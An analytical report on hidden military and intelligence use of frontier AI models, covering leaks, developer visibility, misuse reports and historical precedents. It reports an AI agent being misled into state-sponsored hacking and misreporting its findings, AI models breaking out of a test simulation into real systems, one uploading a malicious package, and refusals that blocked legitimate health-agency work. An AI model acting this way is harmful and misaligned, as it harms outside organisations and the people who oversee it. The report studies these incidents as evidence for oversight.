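Those claims come mainly from unnamed soldiers, and the military disputes that approvals were careless. Tal Mimran, who served ten years as a reserve legal officer, has supported part of the soldiers' account on the record. He told the AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to approve a single strike, and that with AI the military was approving hundreds of strikes a week.

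+972 Magazine, the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian reported in 2025 that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, was training its own language model, similar to ChatGPT, on intercepted Palestinian conversations. One source said the training data contained 100 billion words of Arabic. Commercial models handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects, and OpenAI had refused to let the unit run the company's model on an offline military system.

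Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, who presented himself as the leader of an Israeli military project to build a ChatGPT-like tool using Palestinian surveillance data, described it in a little-noticed lecture at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024. Three unnamed security sources later confirmed the project. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, which carries the Guardian's version of the story, attributes part of the disclosure to the lecture. Ori Goshen, joint head of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the model as reservists.

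The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not tell whether the army had started using it. Their reporting is good evidence that the army was developing the model, but not that it had adopted it. Smaller language models were already in use. According to the magazine's sources, they flagged Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation and helped commanders who knew no Arabic pick people to arrest. The military's spokesperson did not answer specific questions, citing sensitivity, and said only that professionals ensured "maximum accuracy".

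### How a claim gains support

Ten articles that repeat the same unnamed source are no stronger evidence than one. The Venezuela claim became stronger because Axios had its own sources and because Michael, who had reason to know, later spoke on the record. The public also knew by then that Claude ran on classified networks, so the claim didn't depend on any secret technology.

Analysts sometimes infer what the reporting leaves out. The Soufan Center (2026) judged it likely that the military had used Claude inside Maven in Iran, partly because it had used Claude earlier in Venezuela. The Post's sources soon supported that guess. But Claude's role in Venezuela was unknown, so an inference from that operation to Iran could easily have been wrong.

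Of these cases, the Unit 8200 model has the strongest evidence, which comes from a public lecture, three security sources and a company head. The evidence for the Israeli usage figures is also strong, though the outlets may have used some of the same leaked records. If so, their reports that use rose sharply partly repeat the same evidence.

Even a good leak can lose its caveats by the time a civilian tracker records it. The AI Incident Database stores the Journal's Iran article. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor whose entry *Google and Microsoft Provide AI Tools to Israeli Military in Gaza Conflict* (2025) is based on press coverage of the Israeli documents. Its explanation acknowledges uncertainty about how the military applied the AI, but still concludes that the AI "directly contributed" to harm.

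### Late news and dramatic uses

| Event | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli military starts buying GPT-4, August 2023 | January 2025 | 17 months |
| Israeli use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools reaches nearly 200 times its earlier level, March 2024 | February 2025 | 11 months |
| Reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, mid-2024 | June 2026 | About two years |
| US raid in Venezuela, 3 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 41 days |
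| First US strikes on Iran, 28 February 2026 | Early March 2026 | A few days |

The two short delays for Claude are unusual. People on either side of the contract dispute had reasons to show how much the military needed the model or how the company had behaved. Before the dispute, Claude had been available on classified networks for more than a year without a comparable report about an operation. If the two sides had quietly renewed their agreement, the public might still not know about Claude's use in the Venezuela operation.

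Leaked accounts also tend to focus on violent uses of AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, observes that much of the media attention has centred on targeting in Iran. The Post's sources described daily use of Claude across most of the military, yet readers learned almost nothing about how supply officers or personnel clerks used it. That bias makes sense for a newspaper, since a targeting mistake is far more likely to kill people than a mistake in a staff memo. But nobody can tell from these stories what share of military AI use involves targeting.

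Leaks reveal more about some militaries' use of AI than others'. The Israeli figures became public because a foreign company kept records of its customer's use and because employees and former soldiers talked to reporters. A PLA unit that runs a downloaded model has no foreign supplier keeping records of its use, and a soldier who described that use to a foreign journalist would risk severe punishment. The lack of similar stories from China is therefore no evidence that the PLA uses less AI or makes fewer mistakes with it.

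### What officials had already said

| Subject | Already public | Added by leaks |
|---|---|---|
| AI in American targeting | In February 2024 Centcom's technology chief said computer vision had helped find targets in Iraq and Syria | Centcom also used Claude, including for "target identification" |
| Claude on classified networks | Palantir announced it in November 2024 | Use in the Venezuela raid and the Iran war |
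| Israel's use of commercial clouds | In 2024 a colonel praised AI's value in Gaza in front of the logos of Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud services | Growth over time, a contract's value and some of the tasks |
| Unit 8200's language model | Its self-described leader lectured on it in 2024 | The amount of training text, and how the army used smaller models |

The American leaks mostly identified a product and an operation in which it was used, but officials or companies had already advertised the abilities involved. CSIS could describe much of Maven from public demonstrations, budget papers and interviews. The Israeli leaks added more because they included quantities. None of the leaks gave an error rate for a frontier model in use.

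Some facts may never leak because nobody recorded them. Schuyler Moore, the Centcom technology chief, made the 2024 statement after American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had played a part, a Centcom spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

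That case involved image recognition, but the same gap could arise when an analyst reads a language model's answer and retypes it. The NGA now puts a standard label on intelligence products that AI helped generate. It is unclear whether the label stays attached when the information is added to a target file, where an investigator would need it.

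## What AI companies know and publish about state use

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the American strike on the girls' school in Minab. His answer is credible because Anthropic receives no records of what users ask Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, though it can usually look up what members of the public ask.

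### What Anthropic can see

The best evidence on this point is the sworn declarations that Anthropic filed in its California lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways: it trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

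Claude Gov, the government version, has a weaker form of the second layer. Its software scores prompts for risk but cannot block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic never receives the scores. If someone in the government keeps them, they form a record of how often staff make requests that Anthropic's software rates as risky, though it is unclear whether anyone reads them.

Many software companies learn something about their customers when they send out updates, but Anthropic cannot update a Claude model that is already in use. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the Pentagon and the cloud companies test each new model before approving it. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

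In April, Anthropic told the federal appeals court in Washington that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in saying this, because the government's case was that it might sabotage its own model. But the Pentagon, which controls the networks and could easily have shown that the claim was false, offered no evidence against the company's declarations.

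The company still learns some things about how Claude performs for government users. It told the court that government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. In 2025 it learned that Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and worked with its partners to fix the problem.

AI companies can also learn about state use of their models through an integrator. An Anthropic executive reportedly questioned a supplier, apparently Palantir, about the Venezuela raid. The court record does not show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. But Anthropic would have had little need to ask a supplier if it could read the prompts itself.

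Integrators may be less forthcoming with AI developers now. An official quoted in Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* made vague threats to bar subcontractors such as Palantir from using Anthropic's models. After one question led to such threats, an integrator has good reason to tell developers nothing about operations.

### OpenAI's account of its own access

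OpenAI says it can see much more of how the military uses its model. On the page about its February 2026 agreement, OpenAI wrote that its control of the safety software lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It does this partly with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspicious. OpenAI can update these classifiers while the military is using the model.

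A classifier has to process a request to judge it, so OpenAI's software must handle classified prompts. The company has not said whether its staff can read flagged requests, whether the results ever leave the classified network, or how long anyone keeps them. The software might block a request without alerting anyone.

Even with full access to the text, an AI company could not always tell what the military was doing. For example, a request to summarise the movements of 50 phones looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans.

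Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information and quoted in the California ruling. He wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had cut off his company and a direct competitor had announced a deal, so his judgement is not independent. OpenAI's account is not independent either, and no court has tested it.

| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified deployment |
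|---|---|---|
| Can the developer read prompts? | No | Not stated |
| Automatic checks | Record a risk score but block nothing | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Role of the developer's staff | Answer the Pentagon's feedback and requests | Engineers help users; safety researchers are "in the loop" |
| Main evidence | Sworn statements that the government did not rebut | The company's own web page |

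Both companies have staff with security clearances. The Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. According to AIChief, Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy also declared that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had developed such models themselves.

Secrecy can also make a model's faults harder to fix. An engineer with a security clearance who saw the model invent a fact in an intelligence summary could report it to the customer but not to uncleared researchers, who might be best able to fix the fault.

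### Who holds the records

Prompts on a classified network pass through an integrator's software and a cloud host's servers. Either company could hold logs for the government, or the agency could hold its own, but it is unclear which of them keeps logs of classified use, or for how long. German reports that many systems delete questions and answers after each session, so nobody can later check what the model told an analyst.

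Little-known companies may hold some information about errors. Arize AI sells software that monitors AI systems for mistakes and invented answers, and German describes its customers as a fairly even mix of government and commercial clients. Such tools could measure how often a model makes errors in government work, even if the model's developer could not. Arize has no obvious reason to publish the results, and its government customers could reasonably object if it did.

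Integrators occasionally reveal something about demand. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of Ask Sage, told German that the platform's new government subscriptions had levelled off since January 2026. GenAI.mil had opened the month before, so some offices may have decided they no longer needed to pay for a chatbot. If so, staff were moving between tools, a change that no contract database could show. But the evidence is a single remark by Chaillan, who had left the company in February.

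### Safety documents for government versions

When Anthropic, OpenAI or Google releases a major public model, it normally publishes a long safety report, often called a system card, that describes how it tested the model for dangerous knowledge, harmful answers and attempts to deceive users. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish studies of how people use their models and reports on misuse.

AI companies publish far less about the government versions of their models than about the public ones. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it wrote that the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models and refused less often with classified material, but it did not give test scores or refusal rates. It is unclear whether Anthropic has written a separate system card for Claude Gov.

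The commercial model's public system card is a poor guide to Claude Gov, because Anthropic changed the behaviour that such a card measures. A refusal rate measured on the commercial model is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses. The difference matters in practice, as the health agency found in 2025 when the commercial model refused prompts that the agency needed for legitimate work. The government argued about the episode in court.

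Some safety documents for Claude Gov almost certainly exist, because the Pentagon evaluated every new version before using it. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses. The results presumably belong to the department, which has not published them.

The lawsuit provides a small clue to what the tests found. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors. A failed test would have supported that warning, yet the official record behind the designation does not discuss the department's testing. The tests may have found nothing alarming, or they may not have been designed to detect hidden biases or backdoors. The department may also have kept an embarrassing result out of a public case, though it could have given the judge a classified version.

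Even a basic description of the models that replaced Claude is missing. In a September 2026 article, Vincent refers to "military-tuned" models in the introduction and "government-tuned" ones on GenAI.mil in the text, but does not explain the tuning. It could mean extra training on military documents, different standing instructions, fewer refusals or little more than installation on approved servers. Each would call for different safety tests.

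OpenAI wrote in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or models without safety training. That statement does not rule out models with fewer safeguards than the public ChatGPT. The "Mission Models" section of its contract might clarify what safeguards the models have, but officials blacked it out. Readers of OpenAI's public system cards therefore cannot tell whether the cards describe the models that soldiers use.

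### Moving classified work off Claude

The Pentagon has never published a list of the systems that used Claude, but its effort to remove the model gave some indication of how many there were and how firmly Claude was built into them.

About two weeks before the ban, a senior official told Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because competitors were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). At a meeting with Anthropic on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to blacklist the company.

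Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings. That is probably too strong, since GPT-4o also had clearance for a classified cloud. A model can have clearance without being connected to the systems analysts use, which would explain why Emil Michael still described the Pentagon as relying on a single model.

Most of the work was connecting a replacement model. "It wasn't like I could just turn on a few other models," Michael said in May, according to Defense One (2026). Maven Smart System contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, two unnamed people told Reuters (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). A prompt that works well with one model can produce worse answers with another, so engineers would have had to retest each prompt and rewrite some.

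Cloud availability was another obstacle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Maven ran on Amazon's cloud. OpenAI's models were not yet available there when the company signed its agreement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models*.

Michael nevertheless predicted minimal disruption, MeriTalk reported. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO ‘pretty confident’ about life after Anthropic* reported that he expected to finish the transition before the President's deadline. OpenAI's models were already in place by then, and Gemini was next.

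The President's six-month deadline passed on 27 August and the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline on 1 September. On 10 September, Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected the rest to be finished by the end of the month. It is unclear whether the department met that date, which was itself about five weeks after the President's deadline.

Five weeks is a short delay for a large government technology project, and the conflicting court rulings had given officials reason to doubt how binding the original deadline was.

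Civilian agencies stopped using Claude faster than the Pentagon did. The court record shows that the personnel office blocked Claude immediately and that the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March. These agencies had mostly offered Claude as a tool that administrators could switch off. The Pentagon used it inside other companies' products, on networks where every replacement needs approval, and after more than six months it still had a tenth of the work to move off Claude.

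The last tenth of the move was apparently in systems whose names are not public. Maven, the only classified system that most press coverage connects with Claude, had moved months earlier. Anthropic's statement of 26 February listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses, and the unnamed systems may have been used for some of these.

The ban also exposed some civilian work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. Some of this work may have been a joint project that Anthropic had already publicised, which aimed to stop the public from getting help with nuclear weapons from Claude. The orders do not show what else the agency used Claude for.

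The time it takes to remove a model measures how hard it is to replace. It is far weaker evidence of how much commanders trusted the model's answers, because a program that formats reports can be as hard to replace as one that ranks targets.

The migration suggests that the Pentagon depended more on some frontier model than on Claude in particular. It replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok instead of returning to older methods, and Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster. He gave no test results, and he had chosen the replacements. But if users had lost an essential ability, somebody would probably have complained to the press by September.

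Spending records may show little of this. Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models during the transition at "nominal cost", with support from its engineers. If the Pentagon accepted, it could have used Claude heavily for months while paying almost nothing.

### What the companies' misuse reports contain

AI companies know much more about some foreign governments' use of their models than about the Pentagon's. Foreign operators who sign up for a company's publicly available service send their prompts to its own servers, where its investigators can read them.

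Anthropic published the most detailed example in November 2025. Two months earlier, its staff had detected a hacking campaign that they attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

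Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work and that people made only four to six important decisions in each attack. The operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude sometimes mistakenly reported finding passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret.

The report describes the task, the division of labour between people and the model, the rough success rate, and the errors. This kind of information is missing for every military deployment. Anthropic could provide it because it held the logs. Independent security researchers complained that the report contained few technical details they could check, and outsiders have to take the link to the Chinese state largely on trust. The account of what Claude did is more reliable than the account of who was using it, because Anthropic could observe Claude's actions directly.

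OpenAI has published more cases, usually with less detail about each. In February 2024, it and Microsoft described five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The groups had used OpenAI's models mostly for research, translation and help with code. That May, OpenAI reported on covert influence campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, and one by an Israeli company. The campaigns used its models to write comments and articles in several languages, and few real people seemed to engage with them.

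By October 2025, OpenAI had reported shutting down more than 40 networks of accounts. The total includes networks run by ordinary criminals and scammers, so it is not a count of government operations.

An OpenAI case from February 2025 shows how little of a project a single company may see. Users apparently in China had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that monitored social media for posts about protests in the West. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool itself ran on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download. OpenAI was able to report the project only because the developers also used ChatGPT.

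### Who is missing from them

The reports cover only operators who chose an American service, and China's armed forces have good reasons to avoid one. In procurement notices, the PLA has sought DeepSeek or Qwen for closed networks, where no company can monitor their use. Anthropic has also cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which it says has cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That policy may be sensible, but it pushes Chinese users towards domestic models or better-hidden accounts, and Anthropic can't observe either very well.

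Careless operators are also more likely to be caught. A group that sends thousands of requests aimed at 30 organisations will stand out, while an officer who asks for one translation a day from a private account will look like millions of other customers. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how reckless and ambitious state users are. They are also not a reliable measure of growth in state use. If a company reports ten cases one year and 20 the next, use may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators.

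The total number of such networks can't be estimated because the detection rate is unknown. OpenAI's 40 cases would imply about 44 networks if it had caught nine out of ten, but 400 if it had caught one in ten.

The largest omission from misuse reports is permitted use by governments. The reports cover people who broke the rules, and a government with a contract is usually following them. The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft as a paying customer, so its use of them fell outside the scope of OpenAI's threat reports. The Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations. If an American unit had used Claude to break into 30 foreign organisations in September 2025, it could have complied with the policy, and Anthropic would have had no logs from which to write a report.

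## What warning is lost when state use goes unmeasured

Usage counts, incident lists and test results serve partly to warn people early that AI models can do something new or fail in a new way, which gives them a chance to act before the harm grows. Little of this information reaches the public from military and intelligence work, so outsiders may learn late, or never, that a capability exists, that a model is failing, that commanders have come to depend on it, how far a rival has progressed, or that a government has gained new power over its own citizens. The evidence is much stronger for some of these concerns than for others.

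### Capability the public has not seen

Intelligence agencies have sometimes known important things years before anyone published them. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, the science of codes.

In the 1960s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and distributing keys was a huge job for the armed forces. James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, that protected government communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls proving in a classified paper of January 1970 that a shared key was unnecessary in theory. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers and sends out only the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message, but unscrambling it requires the primes, which take far too long to work out from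 the product if they are large enough.

Outsiders later discovered the same ideas independently, and much of the internet's security now relies on them. GCHQ did not reveal until 1997 that it had discovered them first.

| Idea | Secret record | Public record | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | Over six years |
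| A system based on multiplying primes, now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Over three years |
| A way to agree on a key in the open | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976, though he thought of it earlier | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Three months on paper |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | Several researchers, 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

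Even the official history is slightly muddled. The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits the 1973 system to Ellis, but Ellis credits Cocks, whose name is on the paper.

A state can be years ahead with an idea and still not have a capability that anyone uses, and GCHQ gained surprisingly little from its lead. Cocks told Chalkdust (*In conversation with Clifford Cocks*) that the agency thought hard about using his method and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive. Schneier argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ had the mathematics but never understood its significance. Ellis also admits that he and his colleagues had not anticipated one of the early public schemes, though it turned out to be weak.

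People used differential cryptanalysis while it was secret. An analyst takes two messages that differ in a known way, has both encrypted, and follows how the difference changes at each step. The key affects both messages in the same way, so it cancels out when the analyst compares the inputs to a step. Some differences then come out far more often than they would by chance, and with enough pairs of messages the analyst can work out the key.

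IBM's engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, by 1974, when they were designing the Data Encryption Standard, which became the American national standard in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that they strengthened the cipher so that an attacker using this method would have to get the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret, because they would have revealed the technique and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

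Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature until the late 1980s. Biham and Shamir write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before their book went to the publisher. While IBM kept quiet about the American standard's resistance to the attack, many people suspected that the government had hidden a weakness in it. Other designers had no warning, and FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was one of the first to be broken. Coppersmith helped design the American standard and admits to strong opinions about it, but anyone can test how well it resists the attack.

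These cases show that long secret leads are possible, but not how common they are, because historians see only the secrets that governments have released. Ellis wrote that agencies normally allow disclosure only once secrecy has no further benefit.

### Whether states still lead

The cryptography cases may also be a poor guide to frontier models. Ellis had his idea in bed one night and proved it in a few minutes. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and large teams, and private companies have built most of both. On this view, military use follows public capability, so anyone who watches the commercial models will see it coming. The Pentagon's record supports this. The Pentagon buys its models from companies, and ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after OpenAI announced it for the portal.

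Even the most striking recent case of secret knowledge began with companies. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". In the 1970s, by contrast, the agencies had known first. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

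The public still does not know what the discoveries are. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported on a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse called the discovery "new" and "valid" and said his agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not name the affected algorithms, and he said questions about who had made the discovery and why its details were secret were "for NSA".

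Outsiders can't work out the answer from the official advice either. The NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. But Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that its guidance does not describe any of them as broken or weakened, and that none had been approved for national security systems. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

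Governments have a good reason to keep the details quiet, because a published attack on codes in current use could help criminals. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit this one, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers, but it also implies that intelligence agencies might be able to exploit it. Governments issued a warning early, but a company that wants to know whether its own systems are affected has to trust that warning without seeing the details.

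The argument that companies lead is therefore mostly right about who makes the discoveries, but the public may not hear of them. A company can give a result to the government without publishing it, or give an agency early access to a model. According to news reports, the NSA had Anthropic's Mythos around April 2026, when few outsiders could have tested what the agency did with it.

States can also lead in how they use a publicly known model. An intelligence agency has intercepted messages, secret maps and hacking tools that no company has, and it may use a version of the model that refuses less. It seems unlikely that a government secretly has a model years ahead of the commercial ones. A government could plausibly have access to models some months before others do, and a longer lead in hacking or analyzing intercepts, but civilian trackers have no data that would reveal either lead.

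### Failures in use

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

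Other developers could learn from these incidents because Anthropic could find out what its models had done and chose to publish it. The models had also entered other organisations' systems, so the owners might have noticed and complained.

A similar event on a classified network would have no public reporting channel, because Anthropic would not see the logs and the staff who did could not lawfully discuss them. If the model broke into a foreign computer during an operation, the computer's owner might never find out, or might blame a human hacker. An agency could investigate thoroughly and fix its own system while every other user of the same model remained exposed.

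The Pentagon has been reluctant to discuss even its testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that after CDAO's awards to four AI companies in July 2025, a defence official was asked whether the office had vetted the models. The official replied that it was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to answer further questions. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of CDAO's predecessor, called this a missed opportunity. He said he used to talk publicly about testing without revealing anything sensitive, because "I owe it to people". The Pentagon did evaluate each new version of Claude, so the official's reply does not mean that it did no testing.

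Many failures would not look like incidents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop that office tasks such as data processing can feed into important decisions, so small errors can add up until they affect intelligence or a choice of action. For example, a model might wrongly merge two men with the same name in a personnel file. A clerk might call that a nuisance, but it matters a great deal if an analyst later uses the file to decide whom to follow. Khlaaf was describing a risk and did not cite an actual case.

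When state use goes unmeasured, little warning is probably lost about general faults, such as invented facts or bad arithmetic. Far more civilians than soldiers use frontier models, so civilians will probably run into most faults first. The military also has its own testers, who can see things that the public cannot.

The argument that civilian use will expose a model's faults is much less convincing for faults that appear only in military work. Civilians do not ask a model to rank targets, and they rarely face an enemy who plants false documents to mislead it. Military testers may catch such a fault, but a British or Japanese force using the same model might not hear of it. Outsiders would know only that no failures had been reported, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many failures normally become public.

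### How much silence proves

As a hypothetical example, suppose that a kind of failure specific to military use happens twice a year on average. If 5% of cases become public, there will be about one public report every ten years. If half do, there will be about one a year.

Now suppose that an observer does not know whether such failures occur at all and starts with even odds. A year passes without a report. The observer should now think failures somewhat less likely, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much:

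probability that failures occur = (q × s) ÷ (q × s + 1 − q)

Here q is the starting probability, 0.5, and s is the chance of a year without reports if failures do occur. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, s is e (about 2.718) raised to minus the expected number of reports. That makes s 0.905 with 0.1 expected reports and 0.368 with one. If no failures occur, a year without reports is certain, so the last part of the formula is 1 − q.

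With even starting odds, the formula simplifies to s ÷ (s + 1). The result is 47.5% at 5% reporting (0.905 ÷ 1.905) and 26.9% at 50% reporting (0.368 ÷ 1.368).

| | 5% become public | 50% become public |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first report | 10 years | 1 year |
| Average number of failures up to and including the first one reported | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of a silent year even though failures occur | 90% | 37% |
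| Probability that failures occur, after one silent year | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| Silence needed to bring that probability down to 10% | 22 years | 2.2 years |

If only 5% of failures are reported, a year without reports is weak evidence that none occurred. Failures could continue for decades before the lack of reports became good evidence against them, and by then the military would have replaced the model many times.

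In reality nobody outside government knows the reporting rate. If an observer thinks 5% and 50% are equally likely, the chance of a silent year if failures occur is the average of 0.905 and 0.368, or 0.636, and the probability that failures occur drops only to 39%. A silent year also raises the probability of the 5% rate, if failures do occur, from 50% to about 71%. The longer the silence lasts, the more reason the observer has to doubt that failures would be reported.

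The calculation assumes that a report follows a failure immediately, although news of the Ukrainian drone test near Chasiv Yar took about two years to appear. It also assumes that all failures are equally likely to become public, although a strike that kills civilians is far more likely to do so than a wrong translation. A lack of reports is therefore fair evidence against spectacular failures but very poor evidence against less noticeable ones.

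### Dependence on AI in decisions

Staff can become dependent on AI without anything going wrong that would produce an incident report. They begin by asking a model for a summary, then for a first draft of the assessment, and after a few years there may be nobody left who regularly does the work without it.

Some of this use may begin before any official count. Shanahan told DefenseScoop in 2025, months before GenAI.mil opened, that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models although policy did not allow it. He was sure of this but gave no figures.

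The slow removal of Claude is still the best evidence of dependence, but it shows little about how dependence affects an officer's judgement. To assess that, outsiders would need to know how often staff overrule the model, how often they are right to do so, and how well they perform without it.

An official's promise that "a human always decides" does not show that the human adds much. If an officer reviews 100 AI recommendations and rejects two, the other 98 may all have been sound. But if five of the 100 were wrong, the officer approved at least three bad ones. The record of approvals would be identical in both cases.

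Agreement between analysts may also become less reliable. When three people read the same reports separately and reach the same conclusion, a commander has reason to trust it. But if all three used the same model to pick out the important passages, they may all have missed the same one. The commander might not know, and an outside reviewer would have even less chance of finding out.

Armies depend on many machines, and no one expects a modern navy to give up satellite navigation. A good AI model may make decisions better as well as faster. But measurement is more important for military and intelligence AI than for most tools because feedback on mistakes is slow. A navigator whose position is wrong usually finds out when the coast appears in the wrong place. An intelligence officer who wrongly concludes that a neighbour is not planning an attack may not find out until the attack comes, and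 one who wrongly labels a man a militant may never find out.

No published work has measured whether frontier models have made military judgement better or worse. The worry about dependence rests mainly on reasoning, so it is weaker than the case about hidden capability, which has documented precedents.

### Misjudging a rival

Secrecy can make a rival look stronger than it is. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Many Americans came to believe there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union building such missiles sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, blames Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis and false Soviet boasts, along with the real success of the tests.

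American estimates of the Soviet force varied enormously.

| Who made the estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, in 1960 | About 200 missiles | |
| Army and Navy, in 1960 | About 50 missiles | |
| Air Force, in September 1961 | About 50 launchers | About 250 launchers |
| The other intelligence agencies, in September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | 75 to 125 launchers |

The Air Force, which stood to gain the most money from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest estimates. The Army and Navy had less to gain and guessed lower. All three overestimated in 1960. Self-interest can explain why the services disagreed, but the lack of information better explains why they were all too high.

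American officials, like the observer in the example above, had to show that something was absent. From August 1960 the new Corona satellites gave them photographs of large parts of the Soviet Union, and the first fully successful satellite produced more usable pictures than all 24 earlier flights by U-2 spy planes. By September 1961, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Finding few missiles across so much of the likely area was much stronger evidence than finding none in a handful of places. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, had also told the Americans that the boasts were a bluff.

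Better information did not lower every estimate. The agencies kept almost the same estimate of medium-range missiles, 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe, and became more confident in it.

By then the fear had already changed policy. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Yet by 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the gap was in America's favour. Bird and Bird wrote for a CIA publication and give the agency generous credit for solving the puzzle, but the declassified estimates support their account of the numbers.

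The same conditions exist in military AI, including inflated American user counts and Chinese tenders that can be mistaken for working systems. Officers and companies on both sides can use the other's apparent progress to ask for money. But military AI has no equivalent of the Corona spy satellites. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show which models run inside or whether any general uses their advice.

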